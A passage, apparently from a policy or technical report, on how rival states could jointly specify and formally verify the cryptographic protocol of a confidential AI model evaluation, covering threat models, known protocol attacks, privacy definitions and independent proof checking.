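A US delegation negotiating a threat model that week would have had to choose between naming the weak cryptography, which would show a rival's mathematicians where to look, and keeping quiet, which might let the United States read the rival's questions if the specification relied on that cryptography. Even the careful public statement revealed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and not in the US post-quantum standards. Outsiders had already begun to guess at the weaknesses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning with papers that Anthropic had just published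 on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of those standards. The joint statement said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

One possible answer is to let each state add attacker capabilities to the threat model without giving reasons. The form of the rules helps, because each rule describes what the attacker gains but not how. Rule 4 is the same whether B fears a bribed engineer, a stolen key or a mathematical discovery. A state can also hide its real concern among others. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, and readers cannot tell from a long list which entry prompted it.

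A state that wanted the talks to fail could abuse this right by adding capabilities until it reached the last row of the table. The states could agree that whoever adds a capability must also propose a design that survives it, or concede that none exists. That state would not have to reveal why it fears the capability, and both sides would learn early whether the test they were discussing was still feasible.

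The right to add capabilities gives much less protection against a state that plans to use a secret attack, because that state will leave the attack off the list. B's best protection is to name broad outcomes before it has any evidence for them, such as the leak of any chip's signing key or the failure of any single encryption scheme. A's advantage from silence may also be brief. Two companies made their discoveries separately, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

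The states could instead publish, for each property, either a proof or an attack trace for every combination of attacker capabilities. Each government could then look up the combination it fears without telling the other. Four capabilities give 16 combinations, but the states would not need to work through each one separately, because a proof against one combination also covers any subset of it, and an attack that works with one combination also works with any that includes it. At most six proofs per property would cover all the safe combinations. With ten capabilities, there are 1,024 combinations and the maximum rises to 252 proofs, so the states would have to keep the list of capabilities short or accept gaps.

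A state can read a grid's results without revealing its fears, but it reveals them when it chooses between designs. If B rejects a protocol that fails only when someone can forge reports, A learns that B fears forgery. B could reduce this leak by committing in advance to accept only designs that withstand an adversary with, say, any two of the listed capabilities. The grid seems the better starting point of the two methods, with the states keeping the right to add capabilities later if the first list omits something they fear.

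### An assumption nobody wrote down

Both methods cover only what somebody thought to list. Several teams analyzed TLS 1.3 before its release, yet the research community still missed an assumption. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on a mode in which two computers recognize each other by a secret key shared in advance, without certificates. Each computer treats any message protected by that key as coming from its partner. Without learning the key, an attacker can send a computer's opening message back to it. If that computer also accepts incoming connections, it answers itself and treats the connection as one with its partner.

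*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019), written by a co-author of one of the earlier analyses, explains the oversight. His team had used two kinds of model. In one, authentication counted as correct even when the shared key authenticated a client to itself. The other gave each key to only one client and one server, a safeguard missing from the standard. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) later stated the assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles. It also describes two repairs, exchanging the parties' identities after connecting or building both identities into the key.

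The tools could find the problem. In *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA*, Bhandary (2021) reported that a protocol analysis program had found the Selfie attack, which the researchers already knew about, and that her team had formally verified two repairs.

On nadim.computer, the co-author argues that Selfie matters little in practice, because a web client connected to itself will soon receive data that makes no sense and drop the connection. That is reasonable for web traffic but less reassuring for treaty equipment. Suppose State B installs two monitoring devices in the data center with one shared key, and each regularly queries the other to check that it is intact. State A could remove one device and send the other's queries back to it. The remaining device would respond to its own queries, and B would receive regular confirmation that both were intact.

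The states should therefore list what they exclude as carefully as what they include. Each exclusion would get its own line in the threat model, and either state could delete that line and rerun the verifier. If the proof then fails, it depends on the exclusion, and both governments have to decide whether they believe it. For the Selfie attack, the line would have been that no computer acts as both client and server with the same key, which a data center operator could have checked.

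### An attacker the chip makers excluded

Excluding an attack from the written threat model does not protect the system against it. In the fall of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, Wiretap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. In TEE.fail, the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard to observe the data that passes through, and the researchers used this method to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

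An attacker who has the chip's signing keys can produce attestation reports for a machine that offers no protection, so one attack gives State A the capabilities in both rule 4 and rule 5. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, but a state that owns the building and runs the computers already has that control.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no plans to counter it, because AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. A company that rents computers from a large cloud provider may reasonably trust the provider to keep strangers out of the building,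 but in the AI test the host of the machine is the attacker.

The exclusion was therefore wrong for State B even when the attack cost $170,000, a trivial sum for a government. Eleven months before TEE.fail, Scher and Thiergart had warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Two governments that build their test on a commercial enclave also adopt its manufacturer's exclusions, so they need to compare those exclusions with their own lists before they accept any proof that depends on attestation. To protect against these attacks, State B would need to host the machine or help guard it.

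### Cryptographic assumptions with expiry dates

Some assumptions that are sound when the states sign become unsound later. RSA, a widely used encryption and signature scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. The public record for a number from the RSA challenge list stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a member of the team behind the 2020 record estimated that factoring RSA-260 would take roughly three times as much computing as the 2020 record had. Then Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September.

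The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best known general method is

exp((64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as hard. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-896 would take about 30 years on one graphics processor. A 1024-bit key would then take about 900 years on the same processor, or a few days in a data center with 100,000 of them if the work could be divided perfectly. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found ways to forge signatures and factor keys of that size with less work. Keys of 2048 bits, the common minimum today, remained secure against these methods.

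The records do not threaten a specification that uses large keys, but they show that a long period without new results is poor evidence about the next year, and that published results set only a lower limit on a government's secret capabilities. Later disclosures concern newer and larger systems. On 30 November a panel of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice used in two US post-quantum standards. The attack needs far too much computation to be used against the standards, though the cryptographers expect improvements. The panel still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, since large quantum computers could break the older systems much more easily.

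Each cryptographic assumption in the threat model should have an expiry date, after which the model gives the attacker a rule for deriving the private key from the public key. Since this change only adds to what the attacker can do, any proof that already allowed for the scheme being broken remains valid. A grid of compromise scenarios would show in advance which properties would still hold.

The date has to account for how long a secret must last. State A can record B's encrypted questions during the test and decrypt them years later. If the test takes place in 2028 and B wants its questions to stay secret for ten years, the encryption has to hold until 2038. The signature on an attestation report only has to hold until B has checked it, unless the states want to keep the report as evidence for a later dispute.

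Governments already set such dates and have had to bring them forward. Otto reports that a US executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline for completing the post-quantum transition from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A treaty date should likewise be a deadline that either state can bring forward without explanation. To keep a state from using this right to stop the tests, the specification could include a replacement scheme whose proofs are already complete. The treaty's amendment procedure would determine who could extend a date.

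CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break all of them. In the AI test, each state could choose one of the two encryption schemes in a hybrid. B's questions would then stay secret as long as nobody broke the scheme B chose, and B would never have to explain its opinion of A's scheme. The states cannot protect the attestation signature as easily, because the chip produces it with a scheme that the manufacturer chose.

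## Agreeing on the list of properties to prove

After the states agree on the protocol model and the attackers to consider, they still have to list what no attacker may achieve. A verifier checks only the statements on this list. Words such as "secret" and "untraceable" have several exact meanings, and a protocol can satisfy one and violate another. A state can therefore end up with a weaker guarantee than it expected even if nobody has cheated.

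### Single runs and comparisons

The statement "B accepts a result only if the agreed code produced it" is either true or false of each run. In *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2017) call such statements trace properties and give secrecy and authentication as typical examples.

Other goals compare runs. State A might insist that B must not be able to tell which of two models the enclave tested. No single run can show this, because the claim is that whatever B saw with one model, it could equally have seen with the other. Write P(w, q) for the protocol running with weights w and questions q, and f(w, q) for the agreed result. The property is then

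P(w₁, q) ≈ P(w₂, q) whenever f(w₁, q) = f(w₂, q),

where ≈ means that B cannot tell the two apart. Without the condition on the right, the property would fail for every useful test, since B is supposed to notice the difference between a model that passes and one that fails.

Properties that compare two runs of the protocol matter most when a secret is easy to guess. Suppose B picks the topic of its test from a published list of ten. A already knows all ten, so the property "A never knows the topic" is false before the protocol starts. B wants to hide which one it picked, so it needs a proof that A cannot tell, for example, a test on viruses from a test on toxins.

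These properties are harder to prove. According to Hirschi and colleagues, tools that compare a fixed number of sessions can typically handle only two or three. ProVerif and Tamarin can handle an unlimited number, but they use a stricter comparison that some protocols fail even though they are private. Proving everything once against a combined attacker also becomes unreliable, because an extra attacker rule may let one system imitate the other, so that a comparison holds against the stronger attacker and fails against a weaker one. The states would have to repeat the comparison for each attacker, or make every use of an extra capability visible in the model.

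### A list for the AI test

| Property | Who wants it | Attacker it must hold against | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns the weights | A | B, its inspectors and the network | Single run |
| B cannot tell apart two models that get the same result | A | B, which wrote the scoring program | Comparison |
| Nobody learns the questions | B | A, which may host the machine | Single run |
| A cannot tell apart two question sets that give the same result | B | A, which wrote the program that runs the model | Comparison |
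| The result is what the agreed code computes from the loaded weights and questions | Both | A, which may want a false pass, and B, which may want a false fail | Single run |
| The loaded weights match A's earlier commitment | B | A | Single run |
| Every accepted result comes from a new run | Both | Anyone who replays old messages | Single run |
| A does not receive the result before B does | B | A, which may be able to switch off the machine | Single run |
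| An honest run can finish | Both | None | Existence of a run |

If the states test every year, A could present last year's pass again, and a genuine run would still have produced it. To ensure freshness, the property must therefore require each acceptance to correspond to its own run. Protocol analysts call this injective agreement.

Two properties on the list can conflict. The commitment identifies the weights, which lets B check them but also lets B recognize a model that A submits twice. If A wants to hide the resubmission, the enclave could compare the weights with a list of commitments and report only that they match one of them. B would then know that some model on the list had passed, but not which one.

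It is also difficult to stop one side from ending the run after it learns the result. The attacker in the threat model can block any message, so no protocol can satisfy the property "B eventually receives the result". Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that, without a trusted third party, two parties cannot in general guarantee that both learn a result or neither does. The enclave could act as the third party, but it stops working if someone unplugs it.

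The states can control the order instead. If the enclave sends the result to B first and to A only after B confirms receipt, A cannot suppress a failure that it has already seen. B could read the result and never confirm, so A never receives it. This seems the lesser problem, since B asked for the test and the enclave's signature prevents B from altering the result. A could still switch off the machine before any result appears because it expects to fail. The enclave could expose this by sending both states a signed notice when the run starts. The agreement would then have to settle how to treat a run that starts but produces no result, and counting it as a failed test would give B a reason to interrupt the run.

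### The electronic passport dispute

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether strangers can track electronic passports, which contain a chip that communicates by radio. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes the standard for these passports. The standard requires unlinkability, meaning that an unauthorized person must not be able to recognize a previously encountered passport from the radio signals.

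The original protocol is called Basic Access Control (BAC). At the border, a reader scans the printed page and computes two keys from it, one for encryption and one for authentication codes (checksums that only someone with the key can produce). These keys never change. The chip sends the reader a random number, and the reader returns it in an encrypted message with an authentication code. The chip checks the code and then the number. If both are correct, it sends an encrypted reply. Otherwise, it sends an error message. The standard leaves the content of the error message to each country.

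In *Analysing Unlinkability and Anonymity Using the Applied Pi Calculus* (2010), Arapinis, Chothia and colleagues found that this gap made French passports traceable. The French chip sent one error for a wrong code and a different one for a correct code with an old number. An attacker could record a message from a genuine reader to one passport and later replay it to any French passport. Only that passport would return the second error. The attack worked on a real passport, although the researchers' equipment had a range of only 9 centimeters. British, German, Irish and Russian passports sent the same error in both cases, which prevents this attack.

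Arapinis and colleagues gave two definitions of unlinkability. Under the weak one, for any run in which two messages come from the same passport, there must be another run that looks identical to the attacker but in which the messages come from different passports. The strong one requires the real system to be bisimilar to an ideal system in which each passport works only once, so that there is nothing to link. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, whatever the attacker does. The researchers reported checking by hand that the British passport met the strong definition.

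In 2016, *A method for verifying privacy-type properties* presented the first formal security proof of BAC, and Hirschi and colleagues extended the method a year later. They too compared the real system with the ideal one, but used trace equivalence, which requires only that every sequence of messages in one system has a counterpart in the other that looks the same to the attacker. By this definition, nobody can track a passport through BAC.

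*Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity* (Filimonov, Horne and colleagues, 2019) showed that the 2010 claim was false and described an attack. Suppose two readers have each scanned a page and are waiting for a chip's random number. In the ideal system, the readers must hold keys for two different passports. An attacker who takes the number from one passport can give it to the wrong reader, and the passport will answer that reader's message with an error. In the real system, both readers may have scanned the same passport and so hold the same keys, in which case giving the number to either reader doesn't lead to an error.

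Trace equivalence misses this difference. A successful exchange can also happen in the ideal system, where the attacker may simply have chosen the right reader, so no sequence of messages exposes the passport. Bisimilarity also compares what could happen next at each point, so it detects that an error is possible in one system but not the other.

The attack is practical. The attacker blocks the radio link just after a traveler's passport page has been scanned. The traveler assumes the reader is broken and walks away, but the reader still holds the keys. Later the attacker brings a fake reader close to a passport and relays messages between that passport and the original reader. An encrypted reply means it is the passport that was scanned earlier, and an error means it is a different one. Filimonov and colleagues suggest that someone could use this to identify people who had gone through an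 airport's priority lane. The relay has to be fast, since the open-source reader software they tested waited only about 1.1 seconds for an answer. The attack also works only while the reader keeps the scanned data.

Horne and Mauw (2020) describe ICAO's response in *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity*. The agency acknowledged that an attacker could learn that "somebody recently passed through a passport check", but stressed that personal data remained safe and that the current standard included a newer protocol, PACE. Horne and Mauw then found a similar attack on PACE. More than 150 countries issue passports that use one of the two protocols.

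The proof by Hirschi and colleagues is still correct for the property they chose, as Filimonov and colleagues acknowledge. The 2010 claim was wrong even by its own definition. Horne and Mauw trace the error to a bug in ProVerif, which had accepted a faulty proof. After the bug was fixed, the old proof no longer worked, but nobody published a valid proof or a counterexample for the strong definition until 2019. In slides for their 2019 paper, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues also list a false attack from a 2012 doctoral thesis.

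There is a reasonable case for the weaker definition, because a system can fail the strong one even when no practical attack exists, as Arapinis and colleagues warned. Their example is a reader that beeps when it meets the same tag twice. The beep reveals that some tag has returned but not which messages belong to it, so the system fails the strong definition and passes the weak one. But BAC's failure of the strong definition did lead to a limited attack, so two states should investigate such a failure before they dismiss it.

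### What negotiators would have to settle first

Filimonov and colleagues surveyed the analyses of the British passport and found that several other choices could reverse the verdict. One automated tool, DEEPSEC, reported an attack on two sessions when the model fixed in advance which passports took part, but none when the sessions could involve either one passport or two. Another choice is whether the attacker can see the reader's opening message, which is always the same but reveals how many readers are active. The 2019 attack disappears if every session must end before the next starts, because it depends on a reader that is still waiting.

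For each comparison in the AI test, the states would have to agree on:

- the two systems they are comparing, including which models and question sets may appear in them;
- everything the attacker can observe, including error messages, the number and length of messages, and how long a run takes;
- the number of runs and whether they may overlap;
- the exact meaning of "cannot tell apart", such as trace equivalence or bisimilarity.

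A and B should agree on the properties and their definitions before anyone runs a verifier, because afterwards each side will know which definition gives the answer it prefers. Each side has little reason to ask for a strict definition of a property that protects the other, such as the secrecy of B's questions or the protection of A's weights.

If the two states cannot agree, they can try to prove the stricter property. Arapinis and colleagues show that strong unlinkability implies weak unlinkability, so one proof would satisfy both sides. Changing the protocol may be easier than settling the argument. Filimonov and colleagues propose that the passport encrypt its error message together with a random number, so that the error looks like a normal reply. They proved that this repair gives strong unlinkability for a simplified version of the protocol, and they say it also works for BAC and that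 the ICAO standard already permits it. The enclave in the AI test could similarly send messages of the same length and form whether a run succeeds or fails, and only the intended recipient could read the outcome.

### Proofs about a protocol that never finishes

A protocol can pass a secrecy proof simply because it stops before sending the secret. Suppose someone drafting rule 3 of the AI test swaps the channel key and the random number, so that State B expects them in a different order than the enclave uses. No genuine report will match, so B will never send its questions. The verifier will then quickly prove that A cannot learn them. It will also prove every statement of the form "whenever B loads its questions, the enclave is genuine", because B never loads any. Comparing two systems won't expose the error either if both stop at the same point, because they will look identical.

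The proofs are valid but empty. To rule them out, the list has to include a property of a different form:

there is a trace t in Tr(P, T₀) that contains Load(A, w), Load(B, q) and Release(r).

Here T₀ is an attacker that lacks rules 4 and 5 and can only deliver messages. The verifier should return the trace itself, and engineers on both sides should read it to confirm that it is the run they intended.

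One such trace is not enough. An honest run could finish even if the protocol let only passing results leave the enclave, so the states need one finishing run that ends in a pass and another that ends in a fail. For each statement of the form "whenever X happens, Y happened earlier", they also need a run in which X happens, because the statement is trivially true if X never does. These checks take little work compared with the proofs, and they protect against bad faith as well as mistakes. Without them, a state that wanted to avoid the test could sign a specification with flawless secrecy proofs and let the other side discover on the day of the test that the protocol cannot run.

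### What the permitted answer reveals

Even a perfect protocol reveals the result, which depends on the secrets. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k pass/fail answers, so B learns at most k bits from them, even if it chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. Twenty answers can single out one possibility among about a million.

How much the tests reveal depends as much on the form of the answer as on the number of runs. An answer with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits. A pass/fail answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, and if a run can also end in an error, the limit rises to about 1.58. A score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits, so ten scored tests could reveal as much information as 67 pass/fail tests.

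No realistic number of pass/fail answers would let B reconstruct the weights, which contain many billions of bits. But a single answer can be valuable if it reveals whether A trained the model on data from a particular military program. A can also learn about the questions if it sees the results. For example, it can submit one model with its knowledge of viruses removed and another with its knowledge of toxins removed, and see which removal changes the outcome. The states should therefore negotiate a limit on the number of runs per model, to protect A, and a limit on the number of runs per question set, to protect B.

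Designers of nuclear inspection equipment face the same problem. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, propose a way to measure the leak from an information barrier. Let X be the fact that the host wants to protect and Y the answer on the display. The information that Y gives about X is

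I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It depends on what the inspecting party already believes about X, which the host cannot know. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore take the largest value over all possible prior beliefs. A second measure gives the amount that the inspectors learn, under those same worst-case beliefs, about whether the item is genuine. A good design keeps the first number low and the second high.

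They tried this on a simulated device. A genuine item contained cesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which of the latter two was present, a one-bit secret. The device counted gamma rays in one energy band and displayed only "valid" or "invalid". The two genuine versions gave about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second, while the fakes gave about 1,020, 1,700 and 1,750. A fairly wide range of accepted counts could leak nearly 0.8 bits through the display. A narrow range leaked very little and still gave useful evidence that the item was genuine. A design with a separate range for each genuine version leaked a lot at every setting.

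The device is meant to accept both genuine versions, so the leak depends on what inspectors already believe. If they had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt and a fake with yttrium, for example, they would learn the isotope from the answer "valid". Reinhardt and colleagues conclude that an answer reveals nothing about a secret only if the two are statistically independent. A test for knowledge of biological weapons can hardly be independent of a model's other knowledge of biology.

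The measure would work alongside a proof. A protocol verifier can show that B learns nothing beyond the permitted answer, but the usual symbolic models contain no probabilities, so the states would have to calculate separately how much that answer reveals. Reinhardt and colleagues want the host and the inspecting party to build the model for that calculation together. This would be harder for AI than for gamma rays, because nobody has a reliable table of how likely each kind of AI model is to pass. The simple limit of k bits needs no such table, so it is the better starting point for a negotiation.

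### ISO/IEC 29128 as a template

The states could base the format of their list on ISO/IEC 29128, an international standard for verifying cryptographic protocols. Its first part, ISO/IEC (2023), divides a model into a formal specification of the protocol, an adversarial model and a set of security properties, as in the AI test. It requires the Dolev-Yao attacker and permits additional attacker capabilities.

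Under the standard, a submitter gives an independent evaluator the prose specification, the model, the proofs, the name and version of the verifier, and access to the verifier if the evaluator cannot easily get it. The submitter also lists, in plain language, the claimed properties and any extra powers of the attacker. The evaluator then examines the verifier, the model and the proofs. Anyone must be able to review the verifier's code and reproduce its results.

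Some of these rules would have helped in the passport dispute. The 2023 edition no longer accepts informal or handwritten proofs, which would have excluded the claim Arapinis and colleagues checked by hand. Recording the verifier's version makes it possible to find and rerun every proof that a later bug report casts doubt on.

The second part, ISO/IEC (2026), appeared in September 2026 and grades proofs on four assurance levels. A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC (2025), covers finished products and indicates what the levels involve. Level one relies on a tool that has passed tests with known answers. Level two adds a check with a different, independent tool. Level three adds a machine-checked proof that the tool's output is correct, and level four adds a formal verification of the tool itself. A separate scale of three confidence levels distinguishes proofs for a limited number of sessions,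 proofs for an unlimited number, and proofs that also model the cryptography in detail. Two rivals could cite one level from each scale in an agreement instead of inventing their own.

The template is weaker on the choice of properties. The contents of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2011), list only trace properties. The annex on security properties in a January 2023 draft of Part 1 has headings for several kinds of secrecy, integrity and authentication, but none for unlinkability, limits on leakage or stopping a run early. Neither the annex's headings nor the list of what a submitter must provide includes a proof that an honest run can finish. The annex has a heading for "aliveness", but in protocol analysis this usually means only that the other participant has taken part at some point.

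Rivals would also have to change the standard's roles, because it expects one party to submit a protocol and another to evaluate it. State A and State B would each need to do both jobs and approve the same list. The requirement for automated tools also causes a problem for comparisons. Filimonov and colleagues found the passport attack through expert analysis that existing tools could not fully automate, and Horne and Mauw call for better tools for such problems. Two states that accepted only automated proofs might therefore choose the weaker definition because their software can check it. They could avoid this by listing the stricter property as unproved and setting a date by which both sides must try again to prove it.

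## Checking the proof separately, each with its own tools

Suppose the two states have merged their protocol models and agreed on the attackers and the property list, and State A then reports that it has proved every property by computer. State B will want to check this. It could run A's verifier itself, but that might not be enough, because verifiers can have bugs. A bug in ProVerif supported a false claim about British passports that stood from 2010 until 2019. B could also run a different verifier on the same model, or check A's finished proof with a small proof checker.

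| What B does | What this can expose | What B still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same verifier again | A false report by A, or a fault in A's computers | The whole verifier |
| Runs a different verifier on the same model | A bug in one of the verifiers | The translation between their languages, and that the two verifiers do not share a mistake |
| Checks the finished proof with a small proof checker | Any mistake in the search for the proof | The checker, and the definitions that express the protocol in the checker's logic |

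B also relies on the agreed text, its own compiler and its own processor, whichever method it chooses. Rerunning the verifier takes little work, but a bug in it will give the same wrong answer in both countries.

### One model for three verifiers

Verifiers have different input languages, so checking a model with a second verifier normally means rewriting it by hand, and the new version may describe a slightly different protocol. In *SAPIC+* (2022), Cheval, Jacomme and colleagues presented a common language and a program that translates it into the input languages of Tamarin, ProVerif and DeepSec.

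Differences between these tools can reverse a verdict even when none of them has a bug. Suppose a participant checks whether a decrypted message equals "yes", but the message does not decrypt at all. In SAPIC+, the participant takes the "otherwise" branch. With ProVerif's ordinary if-statement, the participant stops, so anything it would have leaked later stays secret. The tools also define the attacker's knowledge differently. Suppose a participant sends the pair (a, b) and then records an event, and the statement to check is that the attacker knows a whenever the event occurs. The statement is true in ProVerif, because the attacker could take the pair apart. It is false in Tamarin, where the attacker knows a only after actually taking the pair apart, which never happens in some runs. SAPIC+ does not allow statements of this form.

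For single-run properties, Cheval and colleagues proved that the translations preserve the verdict. If P is a model in the common language, φ a property, and P′ and φ′ their translations for Tamarin or ProVerif, then

P satisfies φ if and only if P′ satisfies φ′.

The result holds for Tamarin only if the model has no if-statement whose condition includes an operation that can fail, such as decryption. For ProVerif, participants may only take apart messages in ways that a real program could, and the property must have a fairly simple logical form. When both sets of conditions hold, the two tools' results must agree, so if Tamarin proves a property and ProVerif produces a genuine attack on it, there is a bug in one of the tools or in the translation program.

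The guarantee is weaker for comparisons, such as the requirement that B cannot tell apart two models with the same result. A proof of ProVerif's stricter comparison is enough to establish such a requirement, but failure to find one is inconclusive. DeepSec can decide the question exactly, but only for a fixed number of sessions, and SAPIC+ does not translate comparisons for Tamarin. The common language also cannot express ProVerif's version of injective agreement, so the states would have to write the AI test's freshness property separately for ProVerif.

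B also has to trust the translation. The proof for Tamarin extends an earlier 40-page proof, which experts have to read, and it covers the method but not the roughly 5,500 lines of code that Cheval and colleagues added. A cautious state could write its own translator from the published rules and compare the output.

In the main case studies, both Tamarin and ProVerif finished nine of ten models, ProVerif usually within seconds and Tamarin within minutes. The exception was a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, in which connections run inside other connections. ProVerif handled up to five levels of nesting, while Tamarin never finished. Cheval and colleagues also translated the 5G model by Basin and colleagues. Tamarin proved the model's three security properties in about a minute, a third of the time the original needed. ProVerif found six of the seven known attacks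 after the researchers added one setting, but finding the seventh required changing the model.

The five models closest to the AI test concern the signed reports of Intel's enclaves. Tamarin produced a conclusive result for all five. ProVerif did so for three in about a second but never finished the fourth. For the fifth, which contained a real attack, it reported only "cannot be proved" until the researchers adjusted the generated model. If two states each insisted on a different verifier, often only one of them would get a conclusive result.

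SAPIC+ offers a way around this, since one tool can assume an intermediate result that another has proved. In one example, Tamarin proved that an event could happen only once for each timestamp, and ProVerif used this to finish the proof. A combined proof like this is not a double check, because it depends on both tools being right, whereas two complete proofs need only one of them to be right. The states should record whether they have two complete proofs or one combined proof.

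### Proofs that Isabelle can check

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and a small core checks every step. The core represents theorems as a protected type of data that only the accepted rules of logic can create. Other programs can propose proofs, but they cannot make Isabelle accept a wrong one, however complicated or badly written they are, unless the core has a flaw.

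Meier, Cremers and Basin (2012), in *Efficient Construction of Machine-Checked Symbolic Protocol Security Proofs*, built scyther-proof, a verifier that writes out its reasoning for Isabelle to check. The verifier assumes that an attack exists, so the attacker must know some message it should not. It lists every way the attacker could have learned that message, then does the same for any further messages the attacker would have needed. If every case ends in a contradiction, no attack exists. Meier and colleagues first proved in Isabelle that each type of step is valid, so Isabelle only has to confirm that the verifier applied the steps correctly.

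Checking the proofs took much longer than finding them. For the TLS handshake, the tool found the proofs in 0.84 seconds and Isabelle checked them in 48 seconds. For Kerberos IV, a login protocol, finding them took 13 seconds and checking them took 308. Even so, checking took far less time than the six weeks an expert had once spent modeling the TLS handshake and proving it secure in Isabelle by hand. The proofs are also short, averaging 2.5 uses of the main rule per property, so engineers on both sides could read them.

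scyther-proof cannot handle protocols that keep changing records from one session to the next. The AI test may need such records, for example to count how often State A has submitted each model. Hess, Mödersheim and colleagues, in *PSPSP*, cover a class of these protocols. Their tool represents stored information as sets, such as "valid keys" and "revoked keys", and treats all values that belong to the same sets as if they were one value. It then computes a collection F of everything the attacker could ever learn in this simplified protocol, including a special symbol that stands for a successful attack. Isabelle proves the following statement for every rule of the protocol:

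if F covers everything the attacker knows before a step, F also covers everything the attacker knows after it.

If F does not contain the attack symbol, no run of any length can produce an attack. Otherwise, the attack may be real or may exist only because of the simplification.

PSPSP has three settings, which differ in how much of Isabelle the user has to trust. The table gives the time for the fastest version of each check.

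| Protocol | Core checks every step | User also trusts a small, fixed part of Isabelle's code generator | User trusts the whole code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small key server | 29 seconds | 15 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Simplified TLS 1.2 | 4 hours 23 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Travel-card terminals | 11 hours 2 minutes | 36 minutes | 67 seconds |
| TLS with single sign-on | More than 12 hours | 2 hours 58 minutes | 23 seconds |

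The fastest setting suits engineers who are still changing the design. A government can easily wait overnight for the most thorough setting before signing anything.

Hess and colleagues found two errors that justify the effort. The first was in another verifier's distribution, which wrongly marked a model of a security token as correct. They discovered this when they used the model as a test case and tried to verify it in Isabelle. They found the second with PSPSP, in a travel-card protocol belonging to the Danish company Logos, whose terminals may sit in storage for years while the server's keys change. Logos adopted a small repair, and Isabelle accepted the proof of the repaired version, although the model simplifies the real protocol.

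Neither tool would cover every property on the AI test's list. PSPSP cannot prove comparisons, and freshness is hard to express in it because it ignores the order of events except for a rough division into periods. Tamarin can express freshness but has no connection to Isabelle, because it relies on specialized algebraic methods that Hess and colleagues see no easy way to translate. State B could therefore probably demand an Isabelle proof that A cannot learn the questions, but it would have to rely on verifiers for the comparisons.

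### Two surprising Lean proofs

Lean, another proof assistant, checks proofs with its core, called the kernel. It can also export the proofs to a file, so anyone can write a separate program to check them. This makes Lean the best current source of evidence on how well independent checking works, even though the protocol tools above do not produce Lean proofs.

In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a nearly century-old claim about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had built the proof to demonstrate a flaw in Lean's kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that he had also run it through nanoda, an independent checker, which accepted it too. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirmed that a malicious file could use the kernel flaw to prove any statement.

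The two checkers had failed for different reasons. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, the kernel didn't check one expression in a certain kind of definition. nanoda did check it but had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. The proof had an expression in the unchecked spot that the old version of nanoda would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report on nanoda.

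Other bugs surfaced within weeks. On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes of 21 August describe two more routes to a false proof through the kernel's logic. An OpenAI agent had written exploits for one of them, and nanoda caught these. The other got past both the kernel and nanoda, which contained the same mistake. By contrast, *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker in Lean, notes that nobody reported such a bug in the kernel during the release history of the previous version, Lean 3. A clean record may only mean that few people looked, and AI systems have made looking much easier. Machine Logic points out that Isabelle has had such bugs as well.

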